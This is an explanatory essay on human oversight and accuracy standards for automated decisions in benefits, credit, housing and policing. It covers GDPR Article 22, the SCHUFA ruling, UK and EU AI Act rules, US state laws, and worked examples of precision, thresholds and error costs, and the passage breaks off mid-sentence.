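# Human oversight and accuracy standards as safeguards in automated decisions on credit, housing, policing and benefits

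## How an automated decision is made, and where people and accuracy rules come in

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to produce scores and recommendations that officials and companies act on. Lenders use it to approve or refuse loans, landlords to screen tenants, police forces to search for suspects and rank risks, and benefit agencies to check claims for error and fraud. Some of these systems learn patterns from past cases, while others only apply rules that a person wrote, such as an income limit. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, covers both kinds. That seems right, since both a crude formula and a neural network can cut off a family's income.

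Laws and policies on automated decision systems repeatedly include two safeguards, human oversight and accuracy standards. Human oversight assigns people to monitor a system and step in when it goes wrong. An accuracy standard sets a level of performance that the system must reach before and during use. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) described oversight as a centrepiece of global efforts to regulate government algorithms, and argued that people cannot perform the functions such policies assign to them. Whether Green is right depends a good deal on where people are placed in the process and how many errors reach them.

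### One benefit claim, from form to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker with irregular hours claims an income-related benefit. She fills in a form giving her earnings, rent and household. The agency then looks for the same facts in tax files or with a bank, and uses her name, date of birth or an identity number to match the records that seem to be hers. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has data-sharing agreements for this purpose with other government agencies, banks and a credit reference company.

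Software turns the joined records into an output. A simple rule might refer any claim where declared earnings are below taxed earnings by more than a set amount. A model instead gives each fact a weight, usually learned from old cases, and combines the weights into a probability. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes a small example in use outside fraud detection. Claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, send messages to the department through an online journal. The software searches each message for certain words and phrases, weights each one, and calculates the probability that the message is urgent.

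Someone has to choose a threshold for that probability, the score above which the system flags a case. Suppose the warehouse worker's claim scores 0.71 for risk of fraud and the agency has set its threshold at 0.60, so the system flags it. If the agency had chosen 0.75, the same claim would have gone through.

Next an official acts on the flag, perhaps by asking for payslips or refusing the claim. A real system used at this stage is DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a machine-learning classifier that scores requests for an early payment before any money goes out. In its fairness assessment of the model, the department reports that the employee who handles a referral sees no risk rating and is not told that the model made the referral. This removes a rating the employee might defer to because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. It also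 leaves the employee with less information for working out why the case was referred.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the warehouse worker's case, the 0.71 is a prediction, "refer for checks" is a recommendation, the official's refusal is a decision, and stopping the payment is its execution. The distinction matters most when the official adopts every recommendation without thought. Darapaneni and colleagues hold that whoever is responsible for the recommendation is then also responsible for the decision.

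The agency then sends the claimant a notice, and she may appeal. She can hardly show that a fact is wrong if she does not know which fact counted against her. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the British charity Child Poverty Action Group, reports that Universal Credit claimants were notified inconsistently, given inadequate reasons for decisions and not told their appeal rights accurately.

### Where a reviewer can stand

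A reviewer, the person assigned to check a system's outputs, can come in at four points along this path.

Before deployment, a reviewer can study the system's test results, question the choice of records and threshold, and refuse to let the system run. At each decision, an official can open the file and approve the system's recommendation or reject it, which is called an override. Someone can also watch decisions as they go out and halt them when something looks wrong. Afterwards, a reviewer can check a sample of last month's refusals or hear an appeal.

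The EDPS considers supervision of the live system the most consequential of these, because the reviewer can still act before an output takes effect. Checking a sample costs far less in an agency with many thousands of claims, but by the time it turns up a wrongful refusal, the claimant may have gone weeks without money, and no one reviews decisions outside the sample. The same briefing therefore recommends sampling more decisions where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

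Engineers and lawyers usually name these positions with a loop metaphor. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a person *in the loop* as approving each decision, a person *on the loop* as monitoring the system and intervening on exceptions, and a person *over the loop* as setting its objectives and reviewing overall results. In their account, people in the loop typically fail by rubber-stamping decisions when cases arrive too fast, people on the loop by losing attention over long periods of monitoring, and people over the loop by discovering harm to individuals late. They suggest combining the positions according to the stakes, so a lender might let the system approve small loans under general monitoring but require a person's approval above a certain sum.

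These terms are not settled. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. It also recognises systems with the human out of the loop, such as the one the ride-hailing company Grab uses to make over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add the term "human in command" for people who keep ultimate authority over a system and its objectives. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, want the metaphor used much less. They argue that writers use "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without saying what the human does or achieves.

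Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer what looks like the most useful repair, a distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the claim waits, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the refusal goes out anyway, the person is on the loop and works as a switch, able to change the process but not needed for it to run. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate even when the official approves every case without reading it. The time between the automated decision and the review does not matter either. If an agency holds a day's refusals until someone has reviewed the batch, that person can stop any of them, whereas someone who reads the same batch a day after release can only improve later decisions.

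Requiring an official's approval therefore does not prove that the official is a safeguard. Baum and Laux go further and argue that an official whose approval the process needs is part of that process, and does not oversee it merely by approving. One person can both approve decisions and oversee the process, but then has to stand back from work that he or she is also doing. Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions if an agency cannot avoid combining the two roles.

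### What counts as oversight

Twenty researchers in computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields give the fullest recent definition of human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). They define it as "deliberate" work by people to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given job. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because the work must be deliberate, an organisation has to assign the role and train someone for it; a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count. Oversight succeeds under this definition if harm becomes less likely and less severe, regardless of how many staff monitor the system.

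The work itself is a cycle. An overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides whether to act and intervenes, then watches what the intervention did. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs this cycle to run in at least three layers:

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. In the benefit example, an official compares the flag with the claimant's payslips and clears it.
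- *Systemic oversight* deals with patterns over many cases. An analyst might notice that flags on shift workers have doubled since the spring and have the model retrained.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer might find that the flags disadvantage a protected group and order the agency to stop using them.

People in different layers of oversight need to share information, since an official who has cleared five shift workers in a week has evidence that the analyst lacks. Their responsibilities also need to be clearly divided. When the researchers applied their scheme to a hypothetical hiring system that scores video interviews, writing down who did what revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

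### True records and right predictions

"Accuracy" has two senses in this field, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Record accuracy is whether the facts held about a person are true and belong to that person. Predictive accuracy is how often the system's outputs turn out to be right. The PDPC makes the same distinction when it asks how well a dataset's values match the true characteristics of the people or things it describes, and how well a model performs on test data.

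The warehouse worker could be affected by either kind of error. The matching software may have added another woman's wages to her file. The model then works as designed, but on another person's data, and the remedy is to correct the record. Or every fact in the file may be true, but her income rises and falls in a way that resembled fraud in past cases. Since there is no record to correct, someone has to change the model or the threshold, or review her case and see that the inference is wrong. High average accuracy on test data does little to rule out the first problem, because a system can be right about nearly everyone while a few people's files contain someone else's debts or convictions.

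### Ten thousand claims

Predictive accuracy is measured by counting correct and incorrect predictions, and an invented example illustrates most of the terms. An agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its system correctly flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
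| Honest claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The 490 honest claimants the system flags are false positives, and the 20 fraudulent claims it misses are false negatives. The base rate is the share of all checked claims that are fraudulent, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, here 180 out of 670, or about 27%.

So a system that catches nine in ten frauds and flags only 5% of honest claimants is still wrong about 73% of the people it flags. Anyone who mistakes the 5% for the chance that a flagged claimant is honest will badly overestimate how strongly a flag indicates fraud.

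The low base rate does the damage. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, and a small percentage of a very large group can easily exceed a large percentage of a small one. In general:

precision = (base rate × share of fraud caught) ÷ [(base rate × share of fraud caught) + ((1 − base rate) × share of honest claims flagged)]

With the numbers above, precision is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same system would flag 900 claims correctly and 450 wrongly, and its precision would rise to 67%. A precision figure that a vendor correctly reports from one agency may therefore not hold at another where fraud is more or less common.

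Moving the threshold reduces either false positives or false negatives but increases the other, and which error is worse depends on the use. The EDPS contrasts a bank blocking a legitimate transaction, which annoys a customer, with a missed breast cancer, which may kill. A false positive in benefits can cause a missed rent payment, so it should be treated as more serious than a blocked transaction.

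### Why the two safeguards go together

An accuracy standard applies to a system's overall error rates. Suppose the agency must cut wrongful flags from 5% of honest claims to 2%, and its developers do so without missing any more fraud. False positives fall from 490 to 196, and precision rises to about 48%. A reviewer checking the original 670 flags one at a time could not have improved the system itself. But 196 honest people are still flagged, and the standard gives them no further protection because the system already meets it.

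Only a person who looks at the individual case can correct the error for those 196 honest claimants. The score cannot distinguish them from the frauds among the 376 flagged claims, but a reviewer often can by calling an employer. A reviewer can also discover that the wages on file belong to someone else, which no test of the model's average performance would reveal about a particular claimant. But a reviewer who receives only flagged files cannot find any of the 20 frauds that the system missed.

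The accuracy standard also determines how much work reviewers have. If a proper check takes half an hour, reviewing the 670 cases flagged under the looser standard takes 335 hours, and reviewing the 376 flagged under the tighter one takes 188. An agency with 200 hours of staff time can check every case properly only under the tighter standard. Otherwise, its officials will hurry or leave files unopened.

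There is reason to distrust any plan that uses human review in place of accuracy standards, or the reverse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against using reviewers to justify a poor system, because faults are often too subtle for them to spot and an organisation that expects people to catch errors may put less effort into testing. Even when review catches an error, it can come too late. Where police use a system to pick people out for arrest, an officer may examine the match and release an innocent suspect only after the arrest.

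## When the law requires a human reviewer, and what counts as one

Laws use two kinds of test to decide when an organisation owes people extra protection from an automated decision. EU and UK data protection law imposes special duties when no person took a real part in the decision. Under the EU AI Act and Colorado's new law, the duties depend on what the system does or how much it influences the outcome, so they apply even where a person signs every refusal.

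### Article 22 and token review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. A benefit refusal has a legal effect, and the automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example of a decision with a similarly significant effect. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Safeguards then apply, typically including a right to have a human intervene. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police work.

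Article 22 therefore does not apply if a person takes a real part before the decision is made. If nobody does, the applicant can usually ask for a person to review the decision afterwards. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, points out that the first rule gave organisations an incentive to include a person in the process to avoid the restrictions.

European data protection regulators tried to rule out reviewers who simply press "approve". Their guidelines, as quoted by Shoosmiths, require human involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An Austrian court looked for more than formal authority in a 2025 ruling. According to Shoosmiths, the controls that counted against a finding of "solely automated" included training advisers to make independent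 assessments, routinely scrutinizing results, keeping records, and discussing outcomes with the people concerned. Most of these controls leave evidence that an outsider can check.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Sometimes the software and the reviewer belong to different organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, calculates the probability that a person will make future payments and supplies it to banks. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted her data, and said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

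If that were right, Article 22 would offer her very little, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and a bank that had made one could hardly explain a score it had not calculated. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court saw a risk of "circumventing" Article 22 if the score were treated as mere preparation. The court also noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It ruled, in wording reported by the law firm Michalsons, that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it for it to apply.

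Under the ruling, a score supplier's legal position depends on how its customers use the score, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank and as background information at another. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score had determined the refusal, whether credit scoring fell under a lawful exception, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for that exception.

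The refusal rate is one indication of whether a bank relies "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers is close to "almost all cases", while one that refuses 70 is a doubtful case. The rate is imperfect evidence, because a careful loan officer who reads the whole file might refuse most of the same people for their missed payments and existing debts. Low scorers whose other papers are sound would provide better evidence, because if the bank refuses nearly all of them too, the score is determining the outcome.

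Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that the amendments were still being negotiated.

### The UK's replacement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, it finished replacing Article 22 of that law with four new articles from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

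- *Article 22A* defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.
- *Article 22B* keeps a ban, with exceptions, for significant decisions that use special category data, such as health records or ethnic origin. It also bars such decisions where the organisation relies on certain public-interest purposes that the law has approved in advance.
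- *Article 22C* requires four safeguards for every significant solely automated decision. People must get information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
- *Article 22D* lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, saying that a given kind of human involvement is or is not meaningful.

A British lender can now refuse loans automatically based on income and repayment history, provided it has an ordinary lawful basis and supplies the safeguards. Shoosmiths concludes that this largely removes the incentive to add a person before the decision. That incentive remains for special category data, so an agency that uses medical records to decide disability benefits still has a reason to involve its officials enough for them to count as human reviewers.

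The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, gives the most detailed account of what counts. Under its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so has an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
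- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision and must be involved before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. In Baum and Laux's terms, only a person who works as a gate can qualify. The ICO says meaningful involvement is missing when, for example, a bank's software sets credit limits in real time and a person looks at them only if the customer complains. A manager who reviews clocking-in data and then decides to warn a late employee is meaningfully involved.

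The draft also excludes very simple systems. Software that accepts or rejects payment cards by type applies a choice a person already made, so the ICO does not treat its output as the system's decision. A lettings platform that evaluates someone's rental history and behaviour does make a decision. A benefit agency's fixed income limit probably resembles the card rule, but a long formula with 20 inputs is harder to classify. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

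Parallel rules for the police cover only adverse decisions. A force may also withhold the safeguards for listed reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if the decision is reconsidered with meaningful human involvement as soon as practicable. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would seem to fall outside that category even if the official never uses the opportunity.

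Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report of 14 September. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make involvement meaningful, and that the UK GDPR needs strengthening. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) summarises the committee's standard as a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs the practical power to act in the time available.

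A reviewer can be independent without being informed, as with the DWP staff who never see the model's risk rating. The committee's standard is not law. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations among the report's 59 findings. The government's reply was due by 14 November, and Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained on 1 December that none had appeared.

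Article 22C does not apply when officials at a British public body are meaningfully involved in a decision, but the courts can still review it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty fills part of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, about a minister who overruled a council's school plans, the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information the decision requires. Huq would extend those inquiries to whether the AI system is suitable and reliable. The protection is modest because a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, and the duty is part of public law, so it does not bind private lenders or landlords.

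### The AI Act: five abilities and an assignment

Under the EU AI Act, the duties that apply depend on how a system is used. The listed high-risk uses include judging eligibility for public benefits, assessing creditworthiness and several kinds of police work. Having a human reviewer does not take a system off the list. However, the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The list does not name private tenant screening, but it may cover a tool that assesses a tenant's creditworthiness. A provider can also claim an exemption by arguing that its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. The law firm Cooley notes that EU lawmakers rejected a proposal to let providers who claim this exemption skip registration.

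Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to do five things:

- *Understand the system's capacities and limits* well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves oddly. An official who handles fraud flags, for instance, needs to know how many of them are usually wrong.
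- *Stay aware of automation bias.* This is a curious requirement, because a provider can supply warnings and training material but cannot make anyone stay alert. Nor does awareness of a bias remove it.
- *Interpret the output correctly.* A score of 0.71 might be an estimated probability of fraud or only a rank among other claims, and the official needs to know which.
- *Disregard, override or reverse the output*, or decide not to use the system at all in a particular case. A provider could meet the letter of this with an override that takes 12 screens while approval takes one click, though it would struggle to call such oversight effective.
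- *Intervene or stop the system* through a stop button or a similar procedure. In a benefit agency this power would sensibly sit with a manager, since halting the system affects everyone's claims.

Accuracy has its own rule in Article 15, and some face recognition systems need confirmation by two people.

Under Article 26, a deployer such as a lender or agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A provider that builds a good override has met its own obligation even if the deployer assigns oversight to someone untrained. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload.

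These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley attributes the delay mainly to unfinished technical standards, which left companies unable to tell how to show compliance.

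Cooley also gives 2 August 2030 as the date for systems intended for public authorities. The original Act set that date for systems in place before the high-risk rules began, so an agency that buys a new system in 2028 should probably not rely on it.

### The United States

The main federal policy covers the government's own use of AI, but not use by private lenders and landlords. Memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, calls AI high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on rights or safety. This includes decisions about access to housing, credit and government services. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding human sign-off does not exempt a system. The memo gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place, including operator training,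 suitable human oversight and a route to human review or appeal for the people affected. Agencies' chief AI officers may grant waivers.

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Baker Botts' *Colorado repeals and replaces AI Act* says the law's definition of the technology includes scores and recommendations that "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Duties apply when the tool materially influences a consequential decision. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (2026) lists housing, lending and essential government services among the fields the law covers. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new approach as more targeted, focused on transparency,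 notice, recordkeeping and human review.

In early December 2026, the Colorado law was not yet in force. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the state attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that a pending legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

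California chose a test closer to Europe's. In 2025 the state's privacy agency finalised regulations on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending, housing and some other fields. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

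### One clerk and 200 refusals

Suppose a clerk receives 200 recommended refusals a day and approves nearly all of them. She is allowed to reverse any of them, but in a seven-and-a-half-hour day she has two minutes and 15 seconds for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, the day's refusals need 100 hours of work, or more than 13 clerks.

| Rule | Probable result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
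| GDPR Article 22 | The refusals are solely automated, so her employer needs one of the exceptions | She has authority and perhaps competence, and the regulators' test gives no minimum time |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated on the ICO's criteria, but lawful with the four safeguards unless special category data brings in the stricter rule | The guidance is a draft, and a minister can propose a different definition |
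| AI Act, from December 2027 | A listed use stays high-risk whatever she does, and her employer has probably breached Article 26 | Whether "necessary support" includes time |
| M-25-21, if she works for a federal agency | High-impact, with oversight that looks unsuitable | How much oversight is "suitable" |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Covered, because the system materially influences the refusals | Whether her two minutes could count as the human review that the law requires |
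| California, if she works for a covered business | Covered, because she does not analyse the output | How much analysis is enough |

The reviewer's employer will probably point to her power to override the system. If she reversed two of 4,000 refusals last month, a regulator might call her a rubber stamp, and the employer could reply that the system is very accurate. The override rate alone can't settle the dispute. Someone could randomly select 100 of the refusals she approved and spend half an hour checking each. If eight are wrong, her review is missing errors that a proper check would catch. If none are, the employer's reply is more plausible, although she may still be contributing nothing.

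### Should the trigger be broad?

The best argument for a broad trigger is that organisations are poor judges of how far humans are involved in their decisions. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO found many were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. A refused claimant is even less able to judge. Under a narrow trigger, her rights depend on whether a clerk really read her file, which she has no way of knowing.

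A broad trigger, however, covers a vast number of decisions, and review is expensive. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) credits automation with quicker and more consistent decisions, made on criteria that an organisation can audit and improve. Compulsory review of every case loses much of that speed and brings back some of the variation between officials. The benefit may be small. If Green is right that people cannot do what oversight policies require of them, extending the duty to more decisions will mostly add approvals without effective review. Green's review of 41 such policies also warned, in Crick's summary, that they may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

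That objection seems strong against compulsory review of every case, but much weaker against a duty to tell people about the system and review their cases if they ask. If one in ten of the clerk's 200 applicants asked, the checks would take 10 hours a day instead of 100, and each applicant could point the reviewer to the disputed fact. But such a duty helps only people who know they can ask.

It makes sense to give people notice and review on request in a broad range of decisions, and to require review before a decision takes effect only where a mistake would do serious harm before anyone could appeal, as when a family loses its only income. Such a requirement would be worth little without a limit on reviewers' caseloads, and neither Article 22 nor Article 26 sets one.

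## How an accuracy standard is set and tested

The AI Act also sets no numerical accuracy threshold. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life, since performance can drift after launch. Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use given to the deployer.

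The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the meaning of "appropriate" to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks Europe's standards bodies to work out the details, defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. It defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform its intended task. The share of correct outputs, or "statistical accuracy", is only one way to measure that capability. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, points out that this wider meaning can include speed where a slow output could cause harm, as in a connected car.

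This leaves much to the provider, which usually also assesses its own compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, divide the work into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. They illustrate the choices with software that detects skin cancer, but note that fraud is also rare and that the two kinds of error in detecting it also do unequal harm. The example of 10,000 benefit claims shows how much each choice can affect whether a system is judged accurate enough.

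### Software that flags nobody

The system in that example catches 180 of 200 frauds and wrongly flags 490 of 9,800 honest claims. It classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so it is 94.9% accurate. Software that flagged no claims would catch no fraud, but it would be 98% accurate because 9,800 of the claims are honest.

Plain accuracy gives every claim the same weight, and nearly all the claims are honest. Other metrics make the useless software easy to spot, but which real system ranks best depends on the metric. Suppose the agency raises the threshold, and the more cautious version catches 120 frauds and wrongly flags 98 honest claims.

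| Metric | Original system | Cautious version | Flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all claims it gets right | 94.9% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Recall: share of fraud it catches | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Precision: share of flags that are right | 27% | 55% | no flags |
| Balanced accuracy: average of recall and the share of honest claims it leaves alone | 92.5% | 79.5% | 50% |
| F1: precision and recall combined | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0 |

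Balanced accuracy favours the original system and F1 favours the cautious version. Both are respectable metrics, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either.

F1 belongs to a family of scores with an adjustable weight, β:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

F1 sets β at 1. Setting it at 2 gives recall more influence and reverses the ranking, with the original system scoring 0.61 and the cautious version 0.59. Few officials reading a single score in a tender document would guess that the ranking could depend on β. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe, β's effect is not linear, so even someone who knows how much more recall should matter than precision will struggle to choose the right value.

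Another popular metric, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It measures how well the model ranks claims across all possible thresholds, so an agency can't use it to determine how many honest people the model will flag at the threshold the agency uses. It can also be misleadingly high when fraud is very rare.

A score that combines recall and precision hides the trade-off between them, which is the trade-off a regulator most needs to see. Reporting the two separately is better, though someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

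### What a wrongful flag costs

That decision becomes clearer once the agency puts a relative cost on each error. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_FP the harm of flagging an honest claimant, and C_FN the harm of missing a fraud. Flagging does harm only if the claimant is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the claim alone does harm only if it is fraudulent, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

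(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the agency should flag a claim only when the probability of fraud is above 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. It should therefore not flag the warehouse worker whose claim scored 0.71. The expected harm of flagging her is 0.29 × 9, or 2.61, compared with 0.71 for leaving her alone.

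Under the same rule, any threshold implies a judgement about how bad each error is. An agency that uses a threshold of 0.60 is acting as if a wrongful flag were one and a half times as bad as a missed fraud, even if no one there has ever discussed it. The right threshold depends on what the flag does. If it only triggers a request for payslips, a missed fraud might be nine times as bad as a wrongful flag, and the threshold falls to 0.1. An agency could therefore sensibly use the same score with a low threshold for asking questions and a high one for stopping payments.

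The same reasoning applies to whole systems. With a missed fraud costing 1, the choice between the three options in the table depends on the cost of a wrongful flag:

| Cost of a wrongful flag | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.15 | Original system |
| Between about 0.15 and 1.22 | Cautious version |
| Above about 1.22 | Flag nobody |

If a false accusation counts as nine times as harmful as a missed case, the original system does 4,430 units of harm, the cautious version does 962, and flagging nobody does 200. An agency that believes in this ratio should use neither system to accuse people.

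The rule works only if the scores are true probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the claims scored 0.7 turn out to be fraudulent. Many scores are not. If the original system flagged every claim scored above 0.60, at least 60% of its flags would be right if its scores were true probabilities. Only 27% are, so the warehouse worker's 0.71 would greatly overstate the chance that she had committed fraud.

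There is also a moral objection. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that multiplying one kind of error by a fixed factor assumes the two harms can be weighed on one scale, which many people would dispute if one harm is a patient's death. A single ratio also treats a claimant with savings the same as one who will miss the rent. These are good reasons to argue about the ratio, and perhaps to vary it, but refusing to state it doesn't avoid the problem, because every threshold implies a ratio.

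The provider declares the system's accuracy, but the deployer often sets the threshold. Accuracy figures that the provider measured at a threshold of 0.75 don't apply when the same software runs at 0.60, so the instructions for use should give results at several thresholds.

### Outcomes nobody sees

All these calculations assume that someone knows which claims were fraudulent. In practice, the decisions themselves determine which outcomes anyone learns.

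Suppose a lender uses a model to screen 1,000 loan applications, approves 600 and sees 30 of those borrowers default. It doesn't know how many of the 400 applicants it refused would have repaid. If 40 of them would have defaulted, the lender wrongly refused 360 people, but if 240 would have defaulted, it wrongly refused 160. Its records would be the same in both cases, so the records alone can't show how many refusals were mistakes. To estimate that number, the lender could approve a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse and accept some losses.

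Investigating only flagged claims makes a system look better at finding fraud than it is. The benefit agency opens the 670 flagged claims, finds 180 frauds, and records the 9,330 unflagged claims as honest without checking them. Its records therefore show a recall of 100%, or 180 frauds caught out of 180. The true recall is 90% because the system missed 20 frauds, but the recorded figure would still be 100% if it had missed 500.

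A random check of unflagged claims can correct this, but it has to be large. The 20 missed frauds are about one in 467 unflagged claims, so a check of 500 would find one on average, and about a third of such checks would find none. Even if a check of 500 found none, there could still be as many as about 56 missed frauds among the 9,330, at the usual 95% confidence level.

If the agency then trains its next model on these records, the model learns to classify people who resemble the missed frauds as honest. Article 15 addresses feedback loops, but only for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. An agency that replaces its model once a year can have the same problem, but it is less clear whether that clause covers it.

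### Small groups, wide margins

Test data should represent the people the system will assess and exclude the cases used to train it. If one person has several records, it may be better to put them all in either the training data or the test data. A model trained on a claimant's January form may do well on her February form because it was trained on her details, so that result is little evidence of how well it will do on new claimants.

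Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test data. The number of people in each group falls quickly as characteristics are combined. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so 200 cases of fraud spread evenly would leave five in each. A system that misses 40% of the fraud in one combination would still have about an 8% chance of catching all five cases.

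Wrongful flags raise the same difficulty. Say the test data includes 50 honest claimants from a small ethnic group, and the system flags four of them. The false positive rate, the share of honest people it wrongly flags, is 8% for this group, against 5% for everyone. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with such a result. One standard formula that copes well with small samples is

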